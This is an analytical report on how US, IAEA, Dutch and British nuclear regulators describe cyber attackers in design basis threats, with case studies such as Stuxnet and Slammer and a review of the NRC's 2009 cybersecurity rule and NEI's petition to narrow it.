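Guards at a plant can expect some warning, because an armed group must cross the fence to reach the reactor. A licensee cannot watch a cyber attacker prepare in the same way. The group accused of the Wolf Creek intrusion allegedly began its research almost five years before it and prepared much of the attack on other companies' servers, where Wolf Creek's staff could not see it. The accused officers then allegedly worked from outside the plant, so no camera or guard could have spotted them.

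Malware can also keep working after the attackers lose contact with it. In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked communication with the servers that controlled Stuxnet. Copies already on the plant's controllers could keep running without instructions, and Langner found that the attackers had no technical means of stopping them. "Time on site" would therefore have to mean how long the code stays, which depends mainly on how quickly the defenders find it.

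A regulator could still tell licensees to assume an attacker with, say, two years to prepare. Nobody could check that figure against a real attacker's behaviour, but it would help a licensee judge whether to expect malware written for its own model of controller.

#### Suppliers and unwitting insiders

All three attacks went through outside companies on the way to the plant: a consultant, a group of Iranian suppliers and a builder in Michigan. The licensee did not run those companies' networks and may have known little about their security. Langner calls contractors the "royal road" into well-defended sites, because they are allowed to enter and connect their own equipment but usually have weaker security than the site. For the same reason, he thinks it is a mistake to rely on an air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside.

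The NRC's public text describes an insider who helps the attackers. The consultant at Davis-Besse and the Wolf Creek employee who opened the CV fit this description poorly, because neither knew there was an attacker to help. Background checks are meant to identify people who might turn against the plant, so they would not identify a loyal technician with an infected laptop.

Langner argues that unwitting insiders matter much more than the few malicious ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists was more worried about a malicious insider, for whom digital technology could be a "force multiplier". Such a person could attack several critical digital assets at once or give outsiders the passwords. These views are compatible, but they lead to different defences. Scanning every laptop at the gate helps against careless contractors, but a hostile employee with valid passwords may not need to bring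 one in.

#### Many sites at once

Under the DBT, each licensee prepares for an attack on its own plant, and the NRC's exercises test one plant at a time. An armed group would need roughly ten times as many people to attack ten plants on the same day as to attack one. The accused Russian officers could send nearly the same email to hundreds of companies with little more effort than sending it to one.

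Langner thinks attackers will make up for a lack of sophistication by attacking several sites at once. Power stations and chemical plants buy their control systems from a handful of vendors and often set them up in similar ways, so an attack written for one may work on many. Langner notes that shutting down a single power station has little effect on the electricity grid, while shutting down several together could cause failures to spread across it. A licensee that relies on a vendor's engineers for recovery might also find that every other customer needs them on the same day. A threat description written for one site does not cover an attack on several.

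#### No agreed measure of skill

The NRC can specify military training for the armed attacker, and people broadly know what that involves. There is no equivalent standard for hackers, and the obvious substitutes, such as counting the previously unknown flaws an attacker uses, do not work well. The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet would score highly on that count because they exploited several such flaws in Windows. The older version spread only through infected project files for the controllers' programming software, yet Langner considers its attack on the centrifuges about ten times as complex. Even the later versions used only legitimate features of the industrial controllers, not unknown flaws in them.

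How far an attacker gets depends on defences and luck as well as skill, so the attacker's employer is not a reliable guide either. The FSB officers allegedly reached Wolf Creek's business computers with a fake CV, while an indiscriminate worm reached the plant process computer at Davis-Besse. The Department of Justice also charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute with a 2017 attack on a foreign refinery. The malware was supposed to disable the refinery's safety systems while everything appeared normal, but it caused a fault instead, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice.

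The NRC also has fewer cases to learn from. It set the size of the armed force after studying hundreds of terrorist attacks, but few cyber attacks on nuclear sites are public. The NRC (2026) acknowledged in its June proposal to revise its security rules that no licensee has ever made a notification under the section written for cybersecurity events. Licensees have instead used the general reporting channels for safety and security, so the agency has no separate set of cyber reports from which to build a profile of the attacker.

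### When the attacker works for a government

The accused in the Wolf Creek case were officers of a foreign government, and press accounts attribute Stuxnet to two governments. An exemption in the NRC's rules appears to put such attackers outside a licensee's responsibility. Under 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), applicants for a licence need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose" of protecting a plant from an "enemy of the United States". The agency kept the exemption in the new licensing rules for advanced reactors that it issued in March 2026. The wording in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, an unofficial copy of 10 CFR 53.110, is nearly the same.

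The June 2026 proposal more directly describes the DBT as focused on non-state actors, but the NRC offers that description as one reason for changing how people may handle safeguards information. The description is not about the cybersecurity rule, so it does not show that the NRC has excluded state hackers from that rule. It is also an odd argument for relaxing document storage requirements, because governments have strong reasons to steal such files, and the group accused of the Wolf Creek intrusion allegedly sent one of its emails to an NRC account.

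For physical attacks, the exemption separates what a company must handle from what the military must handle. Guards can usually recognise a foreign military by weapons that criminal gangs don't have, such as fighter jets. In a cyber attack, foreign militaries and criminals can use the same techniques. An employee who opens a fake CV can't tell whether a Russian intelligence officer or a teenager wrote it. American prosecutors obtained their indictment more than four years after the Wolf Creek intrusion, and a licensee can't wait that long to learn whether it was responsible for the defence.

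The exemption probably excuses less than it first appears to, because the NRC reads it as covering attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Many people other than soldiers can send deceptive emails, so an attack like the one on Wolf Creek would not fall outside a licensee's duties merely because an FSB officer carried it out. The words "specific purpose" also suggest a narrow exemption, because a licensee installs a firewall against every intruder, including foreign governments. However, the public rules do not make clear whether a licensee must be able to defeat an attack like Stuxnet, which Langner believes only a state could have developed.

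One reply is that a licensee does not need to know who the attacker is, because a defence against a technique works the same way whoever uses it. Firewalls that blocked the outgoing traffic in May 2017 protected other companies from the FSB's emails and would have protected them from a criminal's. If the engineers at Davis-Besse had installed Microsoft's patch, it would have kept Slammer out of their server, whoever wrote the worm. The analog backup kept working even though nobody had identified the worm's author. Langner makes a similar argument about national policy. He thinks relying on theories about what adversaries want is risky, and would rather make industrial plants so hard to attack that non-state groups could not succeed.

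The reply is right about techniques that defenders already know, but a well-funded state can also pay for new ones and keep trying after its first attempts fail. Stuxnet exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and its developers signed parts of it with stolen certificates to make it look legitimate. Antivirus companies had a sample of the early version in 2007 but, by Langner's account, did not recognise it as malware for about six years. A licensee with every available patch and an up-to-date virus scanner would still have been exposed. A useful threat description could therefore omit the attacker's nationality, but it would need to specify how much money, time and original work the licensee should expect an attacker to put in.

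### AI and the age of a threat description

Those quantities can change quickly. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

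The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

The British agency noticed the change in less than three months, whereas the NRC took sixteen months to turn its 2005 proposal into the 2007 rule. Suppose the NRC had published a profile in 2024 that described a cyber attacker as a team of five trained people with six months to prepare. By late 2026, two people with less training might have been able to do the same work in a few weeks with AI agents. The numbers are invented, but the British agency did see speed, cost and persistence changing, and these correspond to the fields for number, training and preparation. The NRC's three-word clause has not gone out of date in this way because it doesn't include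 any of those details.

A description of techniques would have stayed accurate for longer. If the attacks are mostly familiar, patches, firewalls and control over outside connections still stop them, as they would have stopped Slammer. But a licensee has less time to fix a weakness. Davis-Besse had left an available patch uninstalled for more than six months when the worm reached it by chance. Attackers who can search continuously and with little effort are likely to find such a gap sooner.

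AI also weakens the case for a DBT that focuses on non-state attackers. That focus was a reasonable guide to capability as long as only governments could carry out the most demanding attacks. Langner had already argued in 2013 that groups without a state's resources could damage ordinary industrial plants with techniques copied from Stuxnet. Cheap AI agents reduce the labour and expertise such a group needs, so a licensee can now infer less from the term "non-state actor" about the strength of the attack it should prepare for.

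## How the IAEA and other nuclear regulators describe a cyber attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear matters, publishes a blank form for a design basis threat that includes cyber attributes. A government that completed the form would describe a cyber attacker to its nuclear sites in much more detail than the three words the NRC uses publicly. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom also write threat descriptions for their nuclear sites but keep the details from the public. Outsiders can therefore compare how governments produce these descriptions, but not the attackers they describe.

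### From threat information to a threat statement

The IAEA sets out the procedure in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), non-binding guidance that replaced a 2009 guide partly to deal better with cyber attacks. The procedure begins with a national threat assessment, for which officials collect information from intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, cybersecurity centres and the operators of nuclear sites. They also study attacks on other critical infrastructure. They judge each source on its technical expertise as well as its trustworthiness.

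The IAEA recommends that officials consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, attackers who work in stages over a long period, and tampering with hardware or software before delivery. It also recommends examining at least twenty attributes of each threat, from motivation and funding to weapons and transport. These attributes include computer skills, such as reverse engineering, knowledge of control systems and the ability to make an attack look like someone else's work. They also include knowledge of the target, such as its vendors' support procedures and possible entry points for a cyber attack.

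Officials then turn the assessment into a DBT in five steps:

1. They pick out attackers who could cause unacceptable radiological consequences and might want to. They should not drop an attacker because a site's present defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove a defence that the DBT did not call for.
2. They group similar attackers into types. Each type gets attributes that could realistically occur together, not the worst features of every attacker combined.
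3. They adjust the attributes for policy reasons. Caution about gaps in the intelligence tends to raise the assumed capability, while cost may lower it.
4. They tailor the attributes to particular facilities or activities.
5. They consult other authorities and affected parties, and the lead authority settles the text.

The NRC also makes a policy judgment when it limits the DBT to attackers a private guard force can reasonably face. In the IAEA's procedure, that judgment comes after the attackers have been assessed, so anyone with access to the records could see how much policy had changed the result.

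Each government also sets a level of attacker capability above which the government, not the operator, is mainly responsible for defence. The DBT covers attackers below that level. This threshold avoids a problem with the NRC's exemption for an "enemy of the United States", which can seem to depend on who the attacker is. The operator can know its duties without finding out who an intruder works for.

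A government can instead write a representative threat statement, which takes less work and is not tailored to a site. The regulator uses it to choose specific security measures and orders operators to adopt them, without having to share the threat information. In *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* (2021), the IAEA suggests that fixed measures may suit cases where a detailed threat assessment or a DBT is not feasible. An operator then has less freedom to adapt its defence, and the regulator is mainly responsible for choosing measures that work.

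The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the design basis threat (DBT) every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a major event. It also recommends a separate channel for warning operators of urgent threats before the DBT is revised.

### The cyber fields in the IAEA's form

The model DBT has general fields, such as the number of attackers, their funding and their planning skills, along with a group of physical fields and a group of six cyber fields.

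| Field | Choices offered |
|---|---|
| Software tools | Standard software, malware, tools the attackers develop themselves |
| Expertise | Deceiving people, using commercial tools, developing new tools, office systems, process control, the particular system in use |
| Hardware tools | Computer, mobile phone, connection to cables or routers |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | Yes or no |
| Persistence | Long-term attack, repeated attacks, or both |
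| Contributing insider | Someone with authorised access, or who can control plant processes as an ordinary user, administrator or outside vendor |

The form covers the main attributes missing from the NRC's public clause. Its cyber fields include insider help, knowledge of control systems and access through suppliers, and its general field for planning skills includes a "blended attack", which combines cyber and physical means. The IAEA considers a cyber attack alone very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, but such an attack could disable the alarms or access controls that would stop a thief.

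The form still describes physical intruders better than hackers. It has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers, so a hacker working from abroad would share a column with unarmed intruders at the site. The only choices for funding are "low" and "high". "Own developed tools" could mean a short script or something like Stuxnet, and no field covers how much time the attackers have to prepare. The choices for insider support are active or passive and violent or non-violent, which leaves no obvious place for the Wolf Creek employee who opened a fake CV.

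The IAEA deals with unwitting insiders in an annex to its cybersecurity guide, which gives sample profiles of attackers. The insiders include covert agents, people acting under coercion, disgruntled employees and contractors. The outsiders include extremists, recreational hackers, organised criminals, nation states and terrorists. Each profile covers resources, time, tactics, motivation and intentions. For example, recreational hackers and terrorists both have lots of time, but the hackers have little patience and the terrorists are very patient. A further profile covers attacks with no chosen target, and it fits Slammer better than the profiles of people do.

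These profiles are easier to picture than a list of attributes, but they can mislead. The annex describes nation states as normally seeking only to collect information, although Stuxnet had damaged centrifuges more than ten years before the annex was published. The accompanying table does list sabotage among their intentions. The annex's account of current trends cites two reports from 2015, so that part was about six years old on publication. The IAEA offers the profiles as examples and tells users to adapt them.

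A government may write separate DBTs for cyber and physical attack, but the IAEA recommends coordinating their development because both documents could otherwise omit an attack that combines the two. The IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), a more technical guide, shows an operator how to work from a facility's functions to protective measures that are consistent with the threat assessment or DBT, but it does not replace either document.

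### Dutch and British threat documents

The Dutch equivalent of a DBT is the *referentiedreiging*, or reference threat. A decree in Staatsblad (2024), an official gazette, defines it as a long-term analysis of threats of theft or sabotage involving nuclear material, nuclear facilities or information about them. This definition is broader than the NRC's 2007 description of a cyber attack, which did not include copying information.

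Under a regulation in Staatscourant (2010), another official gazette, a minister set the reference threat and communicated it to licence holders. That regulation has since lapsed. According to *Factsheet wijzigingen regelgeving nucleaire drukapparatuur beveiliging ontmanteling op 1 januari 2025* (2025), from the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, some of the old regulation's provisions are now in a decree and others in an ANVS regulation. The public rules do not make clear whether cyber attack has its own threat document or how often officials revise the reference threat.

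An IAEA team reviewed Dutch nuclear security in October 2023. Its summary, *2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands*, praised the government for formally recording the threats it has placed beyond the DBT and for which it has taken primary responsibility. Most countries do not do this. The record is sensitive, but to write it the government has to decide which attacks it would have to handle. The team also found that rules and guidance on cybersecurity needed strengthening, and that several areas lacked clear objectives and measurable criteria. A threat description is of limited use without criteria for judging whether a defence meets it.

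The Netherlands also publishes a cyber threat assessment that is not specific to nuclear sites. *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025*, by the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV, 2025), concluded that generative AI makes it easier to carry out attacks on a larger scale. It also found that governments sometimes involve non-state actors or private organisations in their cyber programmes. That makes the distinction between state and non-state attackers even less useful to an operator.

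More is public about how the British system works. According to *The Threat* (2022), an Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, the government owns the DBT and classifies it as SECRET. The department then responsible for energy issued it, using threat assessments from several departments and agencies. The government reviews the DBT every year and normally revises it every three years. Some sites cannot store SECRET documents, so their staff may have to read the DBT at another company office or a neighbouring site.

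The British DBT is a set of planning assumptions about terrorist groups and other adversaries. It includes threats that operators must defeat and threats that are the state's responsibility, but whose effects operators must still consider how to limit. No statute explicitly requires operators to use the DBT, but ONR approves a site's security plan only if the operator has used it. Operators use it to identify the areas where sabotage would do most harm, to design and test their defences, and to write scenarios for contingency planning.

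In the guide, the DBT is one of several sources of information on cyber risk, along with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. ONR also expects operators to collect and analyse their own threat intelligence, because the DBT may not capture new threats in time. It warns that a state may use new techniques against an important target, which would defeat a defence based only on past attacks. ONR scales this expectation to the site, since an operator with analog equipment, or with no network that handles sensitive nuclear information, would gain little from an elaborate intelligence programme.

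ONR has also helped to produce a public assessment that operators can use without access to the DBT. It asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine threats that could emerge over three years and beyond. ONR's *Emerging cyber security and information assurance threats and risks* describes the result as a joint paper, with a slide deck for senior leaders and a longer technical report.

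### One infected laptop, described in four ways

A regulator could describe a cyber attacker with a list of attributes, a set of scenarios, a capability tier or a list of techniques. Each would describe the following attack differently. An attacker infects a laptop that a contractor's technician uses to service the controllers for a plant's pumps. Unaware of the infection, the technician connects the laptop to a controller, and malware changes the controller's program.

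The IAEA expects attackers to use devices that connect temporarily to sensitive equipment. It recommends assessing any device that could connect this way, such as a maintenance computer. Its profile of contractors includes entry by mobile media or a remote connection.

#### Attributes

In the IAEA's form, officials could enter "yes" for influence over the supply chain, "third party vendor" for the insider, "process control" for expertise and "own developed tools" for software. From these entries, a designer would learn that the laptop is a possible route for an attack and that a scanner that recognises only known malware would not be enough. The plant might provide its own maintenance laptop, keep it on site, and compare the controller's program with a trusted copy after each service.

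An inspector could ask which measure deals with each attribute, but could not tell from the form whether those measures are strong enough, because the attacker might also be able to infect the plant's laptop or the trusted copy.

#### Scenarios

The IAEA recommends that an attack scenario specify the attacker's likely path, the time to get past each barrier and the probability of detection. Under a performance-based approach, operators work with the regulator to write scenarios from the DBT. The laptop scenario would follow the malware through the gate, onto the controller and into its program. An inspector could test the defence by having someone bring in a laptop with a harmless test file and noting where, if anywhere, staff find it.

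The probabilities would be hard to estimate, because an operator cannot measure how often a scanner would catch malware that nobody has seen in the way it can time people climbing a fence. Scenarios can also be too narrow. An operator might prepare thoroughly for the laptop but overlook a memory stick or a new controller that arrives already infected. ONR therefore tells inspectors to check that an operator has considered the full diversity of scenarios.

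#### Capability tiers

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the IAEA have proposed a model of a cyber attacker's capabilities. *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities* (Li, Rowland and Hewes) starts from the capabilities an attacker would need to compromise instrumentation and control systems, which measure and operate plant equipment. The researchers intend the model to help determine security requirements.

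A regulator could use such capabilities to sort attackers into tiers. Here is a simplified set, invented for the laptop example. The lowest-tier attacker uses malware already in circulation. The middle-tier attacker adapts existing tools and understands industrial controllers. The highest-tier attacker writes new malware for the plant's exact controller and tests it on an identical one. An updated scanner may be enough against the lowest tier but would probably miss the highest tier's malware.

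A tier thus specifies how strong a designer must make the defence, which the other formats often do not. An inspector could hire testers and limit them to the tools and preparation time of that tier. But a tier alone does not indicate that the attack may come through a contractor, and people have to agree on what separates one tier from the next.

#### Techniques

A list of techniques would include infecting a contractor's computer, disguising malware as legitimate software, changing a controller's program and showing operators false readings. This format is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector can check whether the plant has a working countermeasure for each technique. Most attackers reuse familiar techniques, so much of the list would stay useful for years. It would not help against unlisted techniques, which is ONR's concern about capable states. It could also lead an operator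 to treat each technique separately and miss how an attacker might combine them.

| Format | What a designer can check | What an inspector can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whether the defence allows for each kind of access, skill and help | Whether the plan deals with every attribute | Broad entries leave the required strength unclear |
| Scenarios | Where the defence would stop or detect a particular attack | Whether it does so in an exercise | Other attacks may get little attention |
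| Capability tier | How strong the defence must be | Whether it withstands testers with that tier's resources | The tier does not specify a route, and its limits are disputable |
| Techniques | Whether there is a countermeasure for each known method | Whether each countermeasure is present and works | The list omits new methods |

A regulator can combine several ways of describing an attacker. The British system, for example, uses a DBT together with site-specific scenarios and current threat intelligence. Attributes and a capability tier suit the DBT because they can stay the same between revisions, while operators can update scenarios and techniques more often.

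The formats also differ in how much a regulator could safely publish. A detailed scenario might show an attacker where a plant expects to detect an intrusion, and a precise tier might show how much effort would defeat its defences. Stating whether the assumed attacker has insider help or can influence suppliers reveals much less. The NRC could therefore publish its entries for several of the IAEA's cyber fields and keep the more precise details in its restricted documents.

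## The 2009 rule and the dispute over which digital assets are critical

The NRC's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, published on March 27, 2009, lists the functions a plant must protect and leaves each licensee to work out which devices those functions depend on. Licensees listed hundreds or thousands of devices per site, and in 2014 the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), asked the NRC to narrow the rule. The NRC denied the request seven years later in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), but admitted that some licensees had probably listed devices they did not need to and that it had underestimated the cost.

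### The rule, clause by clause

The current text of paragraph (a), in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires a licensee to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems and networks are "adequately protected against cyber attacks". The rule defines neither phrase, and the NRC used "high assurance" and "reasonable assurance" interchangeably in its 2021 denial.

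The same sentence requires protection against attacks "up to and including" the DBT in 10 CFR 73.1. That wording implies an upper limit on the attack a licensee must withstand. The public DBT specifies only "a cyber attack", so a reader of both rules cannot tell where that limit is.

Paragraph (a)(1) covers digital systems and networks "associated with" any of the following:

- safety-related functions, such as shutting down the reactor, and the wider group of important-to-safety functions
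- security functions
- emergency preparedness functions, including communications with outside authorities
- support systems, such as backup power or ventilation, if compromising them would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness

Paragraph (a)(2) requires a licensee to stop attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems or data, or interfere with the operation of equipment. The NRC's 2007 description of a cyber attack did not include confidentiality. Because the 2009 rule includes it, a licensee must, for example, stop an intruder from copying guard schedules off a security computer.

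Paragraph (b)(1) requires each licensee to analyse its systems and identify the assets it must protect. Licensees do not have to submit this analysis under paragraph (f), although they had to submit a cybersecurity plan by November 23, 2009. The NRC could therefore approve a plan without seeing the list of devices, but its inspectors can examine the list later at the site.

The remaining paragraphs describe the programme that protects the listed assets. A licensee must be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. It must also train staff and contractors, and evaluate any change to a protected asset before making it. The programme is part of the plant's physical protection programme, but the NRC gave it a separate section of the regulations. The NRC explained that cybersecurity requires technical expertise that security personnel may not have, and that a separate section would be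 easier to extend to other kinds of facility.

Much of the later trouble came from the words "associated with". A pocket calculator that emergency staff use is associated with emergency preparedness in some sense. The NRC says that only assets whose compromise could harm an SSEP function need protection, and it cites paragraph (a)(2) for this limit. But that paragraph mentions harm to data, access and operation, not harm to SSEP functions. Paragraph (a)(1) does contain the limit, but only for support systems. A licensee that read the rule without the guidance could reasonably conclude that it had to protect more than the NRC intended.

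### From function to system to device

The NRC's method for finding critical digital assets (CDAs) has three steps, which the Union of Concerned Scientists described with examples:

1. The licensee makes an inventory of its digital assets in six categories: safety, security, emergency preparedness, control, data acquisition and business.
2. It picks out the critical systems. A system is critical if it performs an SSEP function, or if it affects, supports or protects a system that is critical.
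3. It asks the same questions about the digital devices in those systems. A device that meets the test is a CDA.

The computer that controls the doors to a plant's vital areas is clearly a CDA. It performs a security function, so it belongs to a critical system, and an attacker who changed its program could let an armed group through or lock the guards out. A computer that employees use only to read manuals is a business system. The second step excludes it unless it affects, supports or protects something critical.

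A backup valve position indicator is harder to classify. Operators may look at one during an abnormal event to check whether a valve is open. One commenter on NEI's petition complained that NRC inspectors were treating these indicators as CDAs, which added "hundreds of components" to a plant's programme. The commenter argued that an attack on an indicator might delay the operators' response but would not affect safety. NRC replied that whether an indicator is a CDA depends on each site's analysis.

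That analysis would have to consider false readings as well as the loss of the indicator. Operators would notice a blank indicator and could look for another reading, but they may do the wrong thing if an attacker makes it show "closed" while the valve is open. Stuxnet misled operators at Natanz with false readings. The case for calling the indicator a CDA is stronger if it shares software or a network with the main display, because one attack could then falsify both. It is weaker if operators have several independent ways to check the valve.

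Two comment submissions said the rule should not cover equipment such as the plant process computer, and the NRC again left the decision to the site analysis. The Slammer incident at Davis-Besse did not show how much losing this computer would matter at a running plant, because the reactor there held no fuel.

Leaving these decisions to licensees makes sense because plants differ and their engineers know the equipment best. It also gives licensees a reason to list too many devices. Inspectors can cite a licensee for omitting a device that the NRC considers critical, as they did in the early inspections, while listing an unnecessary device only adds work.

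### Two regulators and the balance of plant

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the electricity grid, also had an interest in the turbines, generators and their controls at nuclear plants. In January 2008 it approved eight mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability rules under FERC's supervision. Each standard exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission".

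That exemption could have left some equipment with no mandatory cybersecurity rule. According to FERC (2009), NRC staff told a joint meeting in April 2008 that the NRC's planned requirements would not extend to systems for keeping power flowing, and that its regulations "go up to a certain point, and end". But the nuclear industry usually uses "facility" to mean the whole plant, so the exemption might have covered the turbine and generator as well as the reactor.

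NEI told FERC there was no gap. It argued that "few, if any" systems at a typical plant served only to keep power flowing, because the failure of such a system could also shut down the reactor or set off a safety system. It also pointed to NEI 04-04, a voluntary cybersecurity programme that every nuclear plant had put in place by May 2008. Plant owners did not want two sets of rules, inspections and records.

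FERC answered that a voluntary programme could not replace an enforceable regulation and that the NRC's cybersecurity rule would cover only part of the balance of plant. In March 2009 it ordered all balance-of-plant equipment to meet the CIP standards, but let licensees seek exceptions for equipment that the NRC's rule already covered.

NERC then surveyed the plants to find the dividing line. According to the law firm Balch & Bingham's summary, *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010), the plants concluded that all their balance-of-plant systems belonged under the NRC's rule, but NERC could not finish until the NRC confirmed this.

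The NRC's commissioners settled the matter on October 21, 2010, by deciding that the cybersecurity rule should cover balance-of-plant equipment with "a nexus to radiological health and safety" (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2010). They expected this to improve nuclear safety and regulatory efficiency. On November 26, the NRC told NERC that no balance-of-plant equipment would remain under the CIP standards (Balch & Bingham, *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance of Plant*, 2010).

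NRC staff defined equipment as having a "nexus" if compromising it could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, which describes how far the chain reaction is speeding up or slowing down. One example is the controller that regulates the flow of water into a boiling water reactor. Too much cold water can speed up the reaction, and too little leaves less water to carry heat away.

Licensees disagreed on how large the effect had to be. In *Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, Gross (2020), a director at NEI, reported that some counted only events that changed the reactor's thermal power by more than 20 percent, while others counted any uncontrolled change. Gross wrote that the stricter reading covered more equipment than the CIP standards did at non-nuclear power stations.

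The NRC's rule now applies to this equipment out to the plant's first connection with the offsite grid. The NRC and FERC signed an agreement in September 2015 on how each would use its authority over cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The NRC cannot limit the powers that Congress gave FERC, so the arrangement depends on the two agencies continuing to cooperate.

The later dispute was partly about whether the 2010 decision had expanded the rule. The NRC denied that it had, arguing that the rule had always covered indirect causes of sabotage. That is hard to reconcile with what NRC staff told FERC in 2008. The NRC has also written in its own guidance that the decision brought in assets previously under FERC's cybersecurity rules, so in practice its programme grew.

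### NEI's 2014 petition

In 2008 NEI had argued that the NRC's rules covered almost everything in the plant, but in 2014 it argued that they covered too much. In *Petition to Amend 10 CFR 73.54*, Pietrangelo (2014) asked the NRC on NEI's behalf to rewrite the list in paragraph (a)(1). Under the proposed text, a licensee would protect computers associated with equipment needed to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and those associated with equipment whose failure would cause a scram (a sudden reactor shutdown). The proposed text would drop the entries for security, emergency preparedness and support systems.

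The argument starts from the rule's purpose of preventing radiological sabotage. For physical attacks, the NRC judges a licensee by whether it can prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, and guards protect the target sets whose loss would lead to either. Pietrangelo objected that licensees protected a much larger set of equipment against cyber attack than against the other threats in the DBT.

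The petition also cited NRC officials. In January 2010, an NRC division director described the rule's "primary intent" as protecting systems whose compromise could lead to radiological sabotage. Commissioner William Ostendorff wrote much the same in his September 2010 memo, which proposed bringing the balance of plant under the rule.

The petition's practical argument was mostly about the number of critical digital assets. Licensees had identified hundreds to thousands per site, in some cases a majority of the digital equipment they used. The lists included fax machines, pagers, radios, hand-held calibration devices and calculators. NEI had compared its members' lists and found that less than 10 percent of the assets were associated with safety-related functions, and less than 1 percent had a link to radiological sabotage.

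Listing an asset as critical created work beyond protecting the device. People with administrative control over the listed systems need criminal and credit checks at least every three years and a psychological reassessment every five, so a longer list meant screening more employees. One commenter added that licensees had to document an assessment of every CDA against a list of technical controls, even those CDAs that could not cause core damage.

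The 1 percent figure depends on what counts as a link to sabotage, which was the point in dispute. NEI's proposed text focused on equipment needed to prevent damage to fuel. But the legal definition of radiological sabotage, which the petition cited, includes acts that could "directly or indirectly" endanger the public through radiation. Including indirect harm would raise the share, though nobody in the dispute offered a figure.

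The scram clause was a practical exception to NEI's principle. Pietrangelo accepted that some balance-of-plant equipment might not be needed to prevent sabotage, but wanted to keep it under the NRC's rule so that plants would not have to answer to FERC as well.

The table compares the two tests. The last column is a reading of NEI's proposed wording, which the NRC never adopted.

| Device | NRC's rule | NEI's proposed text |
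|---|---|---|
| Controller for a pump that cools the core in an accident | Covered | Covered |
| Turbine control whose failure would cause a scram | Covered | Covered |
| Computer that controls the doors to vital areas | Covered | Only if needed to prevent core damage or spent fuel sabotage |
| System for alerting offsite officials | Covered | Not covered |
| Backup valve position indicator | Depends on the site analysis | Only if operators need it to prevent core damage or spent fuel sabotage, or its failure would cause a scram |
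| Unconnected computer for reading manuals | Not covered | Not covered |

### The comments

The NRC received 19 comment submissions by December 2014. Fifteen supported the petition, two opposed it and two made other observations. The supporters wrote that spending money on unimportant devices left less for improvements to plant safety. Some thought existing measures, such as network isolation, maintenance and testing, already protected most digital equipment. One suggested that, apart from target sets and essential security equipment, the rule should cover only shutdowns and disturbances that outsiders cause from beyond the protected area.

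The opponents replied that cyber attacks on important-to-safety functions could contribute to a core melt even if those functions were not on NEI's shorter list. They also warned that a plant with weaker protection for emergency systems might be unable to notify responders. One pointed out that a well-meaning employee could connect an infected memory stick to an isolated system, which is a reason not to focus on attacks from outside the plant.

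The opponents also criticised the existing guidance as too focused on office-style information technology, and argued that some of the changes it called for made plant equipment less predictable. The NRC answered that it knew of no such loss of stability.

### Why the NRC refused

The NRC agreed with NEI that a cybersecurity programme must prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage, but disagreed that this meant protecting only the devices that could directly cause them. A compromised security camera, for example, cannot directly damage fuel, but it may help an armed group reach the equipment that keeps fuel cool. The NRC also included emergency communications, which cannot prevent sabotage, because they reduce the harm to the public if other defences fail.

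The NRC also argued that an attacker can use a harmless device to reach a dangerous one. This is a good reply to some of NEI's examples, such as a hand-held calibration device, which may connect to many instruments in turn and could carry malicious software between them as a technician's laptop could. The argument is weak for other examples, such as a calculator that never connects to anything. It also leaves unclear which devices a licensee should include, since almost any connected device might be a pathway to another. The NRC again relied on the site analysis to decide which pathways matter.

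NEI had complained that the broad wording first appeared in the final rule, so the public had no chance to comment on it. The NRC answered that its October 2006 proposal already covered computer systems whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the 2009 text only added detail. That is a fair account of the agency's intent, but the 2006 proposal applied the condition about harm to every system. In trying to make the wording clearer, the NRC kept that condition only for support systems in the 2009 text, though it later said the limit had been there all along.

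The NRC was more sympathetic about the lists themselves. It acknowledged that many licensees had taken a "conservative approach", including a device when in doubt, and that some had probably listed devices that could not harm an SSEP function. It called this a problem with how licensees applied the rule, not with its wording, and concluded that better guidance would fix it. A 2019 staff review had reached the same conclusion.

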